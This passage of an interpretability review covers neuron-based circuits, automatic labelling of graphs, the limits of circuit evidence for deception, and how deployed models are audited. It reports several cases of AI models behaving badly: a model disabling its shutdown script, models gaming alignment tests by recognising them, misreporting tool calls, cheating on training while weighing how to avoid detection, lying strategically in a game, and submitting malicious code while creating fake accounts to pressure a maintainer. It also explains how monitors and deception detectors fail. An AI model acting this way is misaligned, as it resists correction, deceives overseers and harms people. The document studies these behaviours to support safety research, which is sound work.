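### Features, weights or neurons

Error nodes, splitting and invented shortcuts all come from replacing part of the model with a transcoder. An alternative is to use the model's own neurons, which most researchers had given up on because so many seemed polysemantic.

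*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output as "neurons". An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each of its hidden neurons separately, then mixes the results with a matrix to produce its output. After this mixing, there is little reason for any single number to stand for a concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits for subject-verb agreement were about 100 times smaller with the hidden neurons than with the outputs.

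A better way of choosing neurons closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features. The method, RelP, freezes the model's nonlinear steps at their values for one prompt, much as circuit tracing does, and needs only one backward pass. For a pair of prompts such as "The teachers" and "The teacher", a neuron's score is

(activity on the first prompt − activity on the second) × effect of the neuron on m

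where m is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and the effect is a gradient. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing them almost destroyed it. The connections were much less compact. Explaining 80% of the preference took about 100,000 edges, too many for anyone to read.

The researchers then repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude, including Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, the model answered with capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron turned most answers from the capital into the state. Because the researchers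 chose the 23 neurons themselves, they may have found the groups they were looking for, but the effect of the single neuron doesn't depend on that choice.

Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder scored clearly better than neurons on their measures of graph quality. But for that comparison they set all weakly active neurons to zero, which damages the model. According to the neuron paper, they never tried their own tracing method on all the neurons, so their result doesn't settle whether transcoders give better graphs than neurons.

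In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to have several meanings. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* but now rejects its example of InceptionV1 spreading a car signal over dog neurons, because no later neuron reads that combination. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the network's last layer easy to interpret.

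Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, positive or negative, so a neuron with a different job for each sign counts as two poles with one job each. Many apparent exceptions seem to extend an original meaning. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one accepts as a single job.

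*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks, called experts, on each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Using these, another model could distinguish passages where a neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy, a much easier task than telling similar topics apart. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with predictions based on its description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing that activity.

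Later that month, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 models and found that the result for one model doesn't carry over neatly to others. With the same 2.9% limit, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. The share fell as models grew, but the number of neurons per token, which is what someone reading a circuit has to deal with, rose about twentyfold. Even in Qwen, the 7.8% that remain are 320 neurons in every layer, while the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token across all layers combined. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the CLT leaves much more unexplained, but it shows that accepting error nodes leaves researchers with far fewer units to interpret.

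Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, defend neurons as units of analysis by looking at what they add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. However, changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, so a circuit for even a simple fact may be large.

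*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests whether neurons are useful. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but they were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text.

Parameter decomposition, a third option, splits the model's weights rather than its activations into simpler components. The aim is for only a few components to matter on any one input. The components add up exactly to the original weights, so no error node is needed. But a matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a further rule for choosing a split, just as transcoders need a sparsity penalty. That rule could favour a mechanism that is simpler than the one the model actually uses.

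There is now a strong case for using neurons first when analysing MLP layers, because they need no extra training and can't introduce a step that the model lacks. But a graph with thousands of connections is still hard to read, and attention heads still need a separate explanation.

### Labelling graphs automatically

Larger graphs make manual grouping and labelling less practical. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both for graphs made of neurons. For each neuron, it calculates how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. These two lists describe the neuron's role better than the nearby text does. Beyond the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens were increasingly not enough to explain why a neuron was active.

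ADAG compares two neurons by the similarity of their inputs, p, and the similarity of their outputs, q, with negative values set to zero. It combines these as

similarity = 2pq / (p + q)

If either is zero, the result is zero, so neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions end up in different groups. A language model then writes labels for each group. Another model uses each label to predict the group's input or output values, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

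Arora and colleagues compared these labels with a human expert's on the eight hand-made groups in the Dallas circuit. For inputs, the average scores were almost equal, at 0.774 for the language model and 0.779 for the human. For outputs, the language model scored much higher, at 0.812 against 0.648. The comparison favours the language model, because ADAG keeps the best of 20 attempts and a language model does the scoring. The averages also hide some failures, such as the inputs of the "say Austin" group, where the language model scored 0.437 and the human 0.665.

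The procedure recovered recognisable groups for the Dallas prompt without human help, although the researchers chose how many groups to make. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas". Switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

They also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains about "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left and is in a hurry, and the model may recommend taking all five. It gave harmful advice in 28% of answers without any intervention. The table shows the rate when the researchers switched a group off or doubled its activity, with 50 answers for each:

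| Automatic label | Switched off (%) | Doubled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88 | 20 |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12 | 90 |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0 | 52 |
| Medication safety deflection | 0 | 38 |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56 | 38 |

The first two groups behave as their labels suggest, and they point to a plausible cause, since the word "ridiculous" activates the second. But the last two labels are misleading. Switching off "medication safety deflection" should make the model less safe, yet it eliminated the harmful advice. An auditor who trusted the labels might have switched off "unsafe pill advice framing" to make the model safer, but doing so doubled the harmful advice.

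## How far a circuit can support a claim of deception

Misleading labels such as "medication safety deflection" are more harmful in an accusation of deception, because the accusation combines four claims and a label supports at most one of them. The table shows what evidence a circuit could add for each claim.

| Claim | What a circuit could contribute | What else could explain the evidence |
|---|---|---|
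| The model states something false | Very little, since checking the facts is enough | Error, fiction, role-play |
| It represents the truth | Features for the true answer, which also produce that answer on other prompts | The features respond to a word in the prompt or to someone else's opinion |
| This representation helps cause the false statement | A tested path from those features to the statement | A hint or habit produces the statement, or the intervention did general damage |
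| The model makes the statement in order to mislead | Features for a goal or for the listener's beliefs, with a tested effect on the statement | An instruction to play a part, a trained refusal, imitation of human text |

A model that says something false without representing the truth is mistaken or guessing. Even if it represents the truth, it may not use it, just as the models writing children's stories hardly used the information from which a probe could predict the animal. And even a model that uses the truth to choose a convincing lie may be doing so only because a user asked it to write a liar's lines for a play.

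### False explanations and withheld answers

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 is false, but the circuit gives no reason to call it deceptive. The model has features that do the adding, but nobody has found a feature representing the fact that it adds this way, and a model can use a method without being able to describe it.

In the cosine problem, the tested circuit shows that the model worked backwards from the user's hint. But it doesn't show whether the model represented the difference between calculating and working backwards, or whether it was trying to hide that difference. A habit of making written steps lead to the expected answer could produce the same graph.

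The experiment in which a statement of harmful intent made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer two-option questions incorrectly supports more of the deception claim. Anthropic researchers chose this task partly to study whether the model still represents the right answer and whether it withholds that answer strategically. Suppressing one refusal feature restored most of the correct answers, so the model must still have had what it needed to give them. The feature lowers attention to the correct option, which also links the refusal to the wrong answers.

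The evidence of an intention to mislead is much weaker. With two options, a model that used the right answer to pick the wrong one would score close to 0%. Claude scored 48.1%, about what it would score if it had lost access to the answer and guessed. It may have reliably chosen the wrong option on some questions, which the average would not show, but a simpler explanation is a trained refusal that cannot be expressed in a one-letter answer.

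Researchers can test for a motive by varying the reasons for lying, much as Lindsey and colleagues varied the hint. If a model is trying to mislead, its statement should change when the listener already knows the truth, or when misleading the listener would no longer serve the model's goal. A graph could then show whether features for the goal or for the listener's beliefs produce this change. The graphs of the reward-bias model come closest to this kind of evidence because they connect a represented goal to odd advice, but they don't trace a lie.

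Behaviour that looks purposeful can come from confusion. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a series of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. They reached this explanation without examining the model's internals, and anyone who traced the circuit first could easily have started with the wrong question.

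### Why a "deception" feature proves little

A feature might be labelled "deception" because it activates on crime novels, reports of fraud or discussions of lying. When a model lies successfully, it writes text that looks honest, and its internal activity need not resemble its activity when it reads about fraud. The desperation features in Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same difference between discussing something and acting on it.

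*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic feature labels on strategic lying. The researchers had 38 models play a game in which lying could help them win, and models from every family lied. In the models they could examine with sparse autoencoders, features automatically labelled as related to deception were rarely active during the lies, and steering more than 100 of these features did not prevent lying.

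In a second test, about insider trading, however, the overall pattern of activity across unlabelled features separated deceptive answers from compliant ones, so the labels may have been a bigger problem than the features. But deceptive and compliant answers also differ in what they discuss, so a pattern that separates them in one scenario may have little to do with deception in general.

An active deception feature is also ambiguous. The model may be reading about a scam, writing dialogue for a con artist, considering a lie and rejecting it, or suspecting that someone is deceiving it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a simulated blackmail test in which Claude chose not to blackmail anyone. One description of Claude's internal activity during the test included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A monitor that reacted to any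 sign of manipulation could have flagged Claude for correctly noticing what its testers were doing.

Classifiers trained to detect lies have a similar weakness. Nanda and colleagues point out that a detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a written decision to lie, could score very well on a benchmark and still miss actual strategic deception. They also expected classifiers built on a few sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data because people could interpret them, but this turned out to be mostly false.

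To use a deception feature as evidence, a researcher has to find out what it does. If suppressing it makes the model tell the truth, while suppressing equally active features does not, the feature probably contributes to the lie. The researcher still has to check that the model hasn't merely become less fluent, more cautious or less willing to play a role.

### When a finding counts for more than a failure to find

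Suppose a researcher traces the circuit behind a false statement, settles the feature labels before running any tests, and predicts how changing the features for the truth or the goal will change the statement. If the original model behaves as predicted, and changing random features doesn't have the same effect, this is good evidence of why the model made that statement on that prompt. The evidence doesn't automatically apply to other prompts, where a direct learned association might produce the same answer, as it did with chocolate in recipes.

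A failure to find deception is much harder to interpret. The crucial step may lie in one of the gaps described earlier, such as error nodes, inactive features or frozen attention patterns. The researcher may also have traced the wrong token or failed to recognise the circuit. The developers of circuit tracing say that finding nothing would justify only a "very modest update".

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of the difference. In the auditing game with the reward-bias model, agents using natural language autoencoders found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to its training data. Agents without this tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, according to Anthropic. Suppose that an audit of another model finds a hidden goal 15% of the time when there is one, and wrongly reports one 1% of the time when there isn't. If the auditor initially puts the probability of a hidden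 goal at 10%, then

P(goal, given a finding) = (0.10 × 0.15) / (0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.63

P(goal, given no finding) = (0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.09

A finding raises the probability from 10% to about 63%, while finding nothing lowers it only to about 9%. The first result depends heavily on the assumed 1% false-alarm rate. If that rate were 10%, a finding would raise the probability only to about 14%. A label that merely sounds suspicious probably produces many false alarms, and interventions are valuable because they can eliminate some of them.

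Repeated audits help only to the extent that they can fail for different reasons. If twenty independent attempts each had a 15% chance of success, at least one would find the goal 96% of the time. But if the tool has no representation of the goal, all twenty will miss it.

### One token in a long transcript

An attribution graph explains one token, but an agent that plans, calls tools and reports on its work may produce many thousands. At the earlier estimate of about two hours per graph, reading one for every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Automatic labelling would reduce the time, but an auditor would then rely on labels that can be as misleading as those in the pill example.

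An analyst therefore has to choose a few tokens to trace, and the most suspicious sentence may not be the best place to look. Suppose an agent falsely writes that all its tests passed, then produces a confident summary. A graph for the summary may only lead back to the false sentence, because the model is continuing from its own text. A graph for the false sentence may lead back to a plan written several thousand tokens earlier. Both graphs could be correct without showing why the agent made the plan.

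Omissions are harder to trace. If an agent deletes a file and never mentions it, no output token corresponds to the omission. A researcher can ask why the model produced one token rather than another, but first has to identify a point where the model could have begun to mention the deletion.

Nanda and colleagues include conversations, tool use and the random selection of tokens among the obstacles to reverse engineering modern models. All three make the overall algorithm more complicated than a single pass through the network. For example, a token chosen at random from several likely candidates can change what the agent does next. Even with a perfect circuit for every token, researchers would still have to account for the text, tool results and random choices that connect them.

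### What auditors of deployed models use

Researchers auditing deployed models usually begin with a question about behaviour and then use whichever tools help answer it. Nanda and colleagues describe one such audit, of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. It had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

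Anthropic's interpretability researchers calculated a direction for awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoder features did no better. The result shows that the original 0% depended on something the intervention changed. Whether the 8% describes how the model would behave in real use is less certain, because steering can have side effects, and Nanda and colleagues consider ruling these out a core difficulty.

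For Claude Opus 4.6, the auditors also used natural language autoencoders, which put a model's activity into words. These helped explain why early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. In five transcripts, each with a different language, signs of that language appeared well before the model began to use it. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The cause was a mistake in the data, though an auditor who saw only the answers might have suspected a hidden purpose.

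The same audit included cases in which the model misreported tool calls. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they checked the conclusions of their case studies with steering, attribution graphs or inspection of the training data. Graphs were thus one way to check a hypothesis that a quicker tool had suggested. When a model misreports a result, a graph can help show whether the number in the answer came from the tool's output, from an estimate the model had already made, or from somewhere else in the prompt. A description in words can suggest one of these sources, but it doesn't show that the source affected the answer. Neither method establishes a motive just by identifying where the number came from.

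The most striking descriptions concern things a model represents but doesn't write down. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the tool's output indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. The output also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 or a similar model recognised tests more often than it admitted. On a test of destructive actions during coding, Anthropic reports signs of this recognition 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned suspecting a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

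The contrast with real conversations is encouraging, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that making tests more realistic reduced the signs of suspicion. But both results could have another explanation. Before its main training, the tool learns to summarise text from the model's activity, using summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. If the activity contains information about an artificial-looking scenario, the tool might add a suspicion that fits it. It would then report more suspicion on unrealistic tests even if the model itself hadn't formed any.

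Interventions can test the descriptions. For the couplet about the carrot, the tool's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, a house and cheese. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity and steered the model with the difference between them. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd text. This suggests that the description captured something the model uses. A similar edit to a description of concealment could show whether the model's behaviour depends on what is described, provided that the edit changed nothing else important.

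The tool reconstructs 60% to 80% of the variation in the model's activity, and the details it invents are often related to the real subject of the text, such as the name of a king from a dynasty the text mentions. A claim about the model's reasoning is harder to check against the transcript than an invented quotation is. The tool also needs a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every token it examines. Anthropic considers it impractical for every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training, so researchers still have to choose where to look.

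The Jacobian lens, which takes less work than tracing a circuit, reads out concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers. It uses gradients averaged over many token positions, some of which contribute mostly noise. In October 2026, Anthropic published a version that groups similar activity, calculates the gradients separately for each group and largely discards groups that give poor results. This version more reliably identified intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The lens could help show that a model represented the truth while writing something false, but it would take a separate test to show that the representation of the truth contributed to the false statement.

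### Investigating incidents

Some of the behaviour under investigation now occurs outside simulations. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Creating fake accounts is plainly deceptive. It is harder to determine why the model did it, and in particular whether it thought the maintainer was a real person.

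The institute reported in October that it had replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This didn't lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. So a mistaken belief that the target was fictional doesn't sufficiently explain the attacks, unless the model didn't believe what it was told. An internal measure of disbelief could help settle whether it did. A graph of one token in the malicious code would be much less useful, since the token might depend only on what the code had to do.

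*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing need for investigations of this kind. They often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation influenced its decision. Circuit tracing addresses the second question most directly, but only after someone has found a decision small enough to trace.

### Two laboratories change priorities

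Nanda and colleagues announced on 1 December 2025 that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Under their new approach, which they call pragmatic interpretability, a project should start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI. Researchers should then choose a "proxy task", a test on current models that shows whether the research is making progress (for example, finding the hidden goal of the reward-bias model). They should try simple methods first, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering, and develop more complicated ones only if these fail.

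Nanda and colleagues' reasons include disappointing progress with sparse autoencoders, the team's focus for much of 2024. Researchers had improved the trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features, but the team found it hard to say how much a given improvement mattered. Nobody knows how small a nonzero error must be before the features become a reliable guide to the model. The team learned more from tests on practical tasks. Autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but once researchers knew what they wanted to study, a dataset made for the purpose usually worked better.

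Nanda and colleagues had other reasons to doubt that near-complete reverse engineering was within reach. Models compensate for damage, which makes interventions hard to interpret, and models designed to be easier to understand show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete at the frontier. But the group still calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several", and thinks attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has the transcoders and can make graphs easily.

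Nanda, one of the founders of the field, has also become sceptical. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

Anthropic described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and explaining how those parts interact. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise from training.

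A model's written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This complicates the advice to try simple methods first. Reading the chain of thought was enough to explain why Gemini resisted shutdown, but it would be less reliable for a model that did more of its reasoning internally. Lindsey concludes that the need for monitors that inspect a model's activity directly has become more urgent.

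### The case for continuing full reverse engineering

Practical tasks may be a poor guide to which basic research will matter. In a comment on the DeepMind announcement, one critic argued that people can hardly ever predict how a major breakthrough will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to do so before developing their theories. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true of some research. Their team disagrees about how much basic research to do, and they think some fraction of the field should pursue it. But they expect researchers to find it more attractive than its value justifies, so they would move the next researcher towards practical problems.

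A second objection is that practical tools can improve a score without explaining the model. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh warns that a tool that puts activity into words can hallucinate the very thoughts someone wants to monitor, and says researchers should decide whether they want to understand the machine or improve a metric. The warning is justified for untested descriptions, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked theirs by other means. Circuits also have invented steps, as with the toy network whose two-step calculation became a single step in the circuit.

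The need to rule out deception is probably a better argument for full reverse engineering. A probe or a circuit for one prompt can help confirm a particular suspicion, but to show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving people in some other situation, researchers would need to know much more about the parts they haven't examined. Monitoring can partly make up for this, but only if the monitor detects deception when it happens.

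The technical problem may also be easier than it looked in 2025. Cammarata believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and proposes using AI agents to study neurons and circuits at a scale people couldn't manage. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) finds it reasonable to expect that at least some of Goodfire's work on neurons will carry over to the leading laboratories' models, but points out that outsiders can't check this because those architectures aren't public. Even if most neurons have clear individual roles, a claim that a model is not deceptive would still depend on how those neurons work together over the many thousands of tokens an agent writes.
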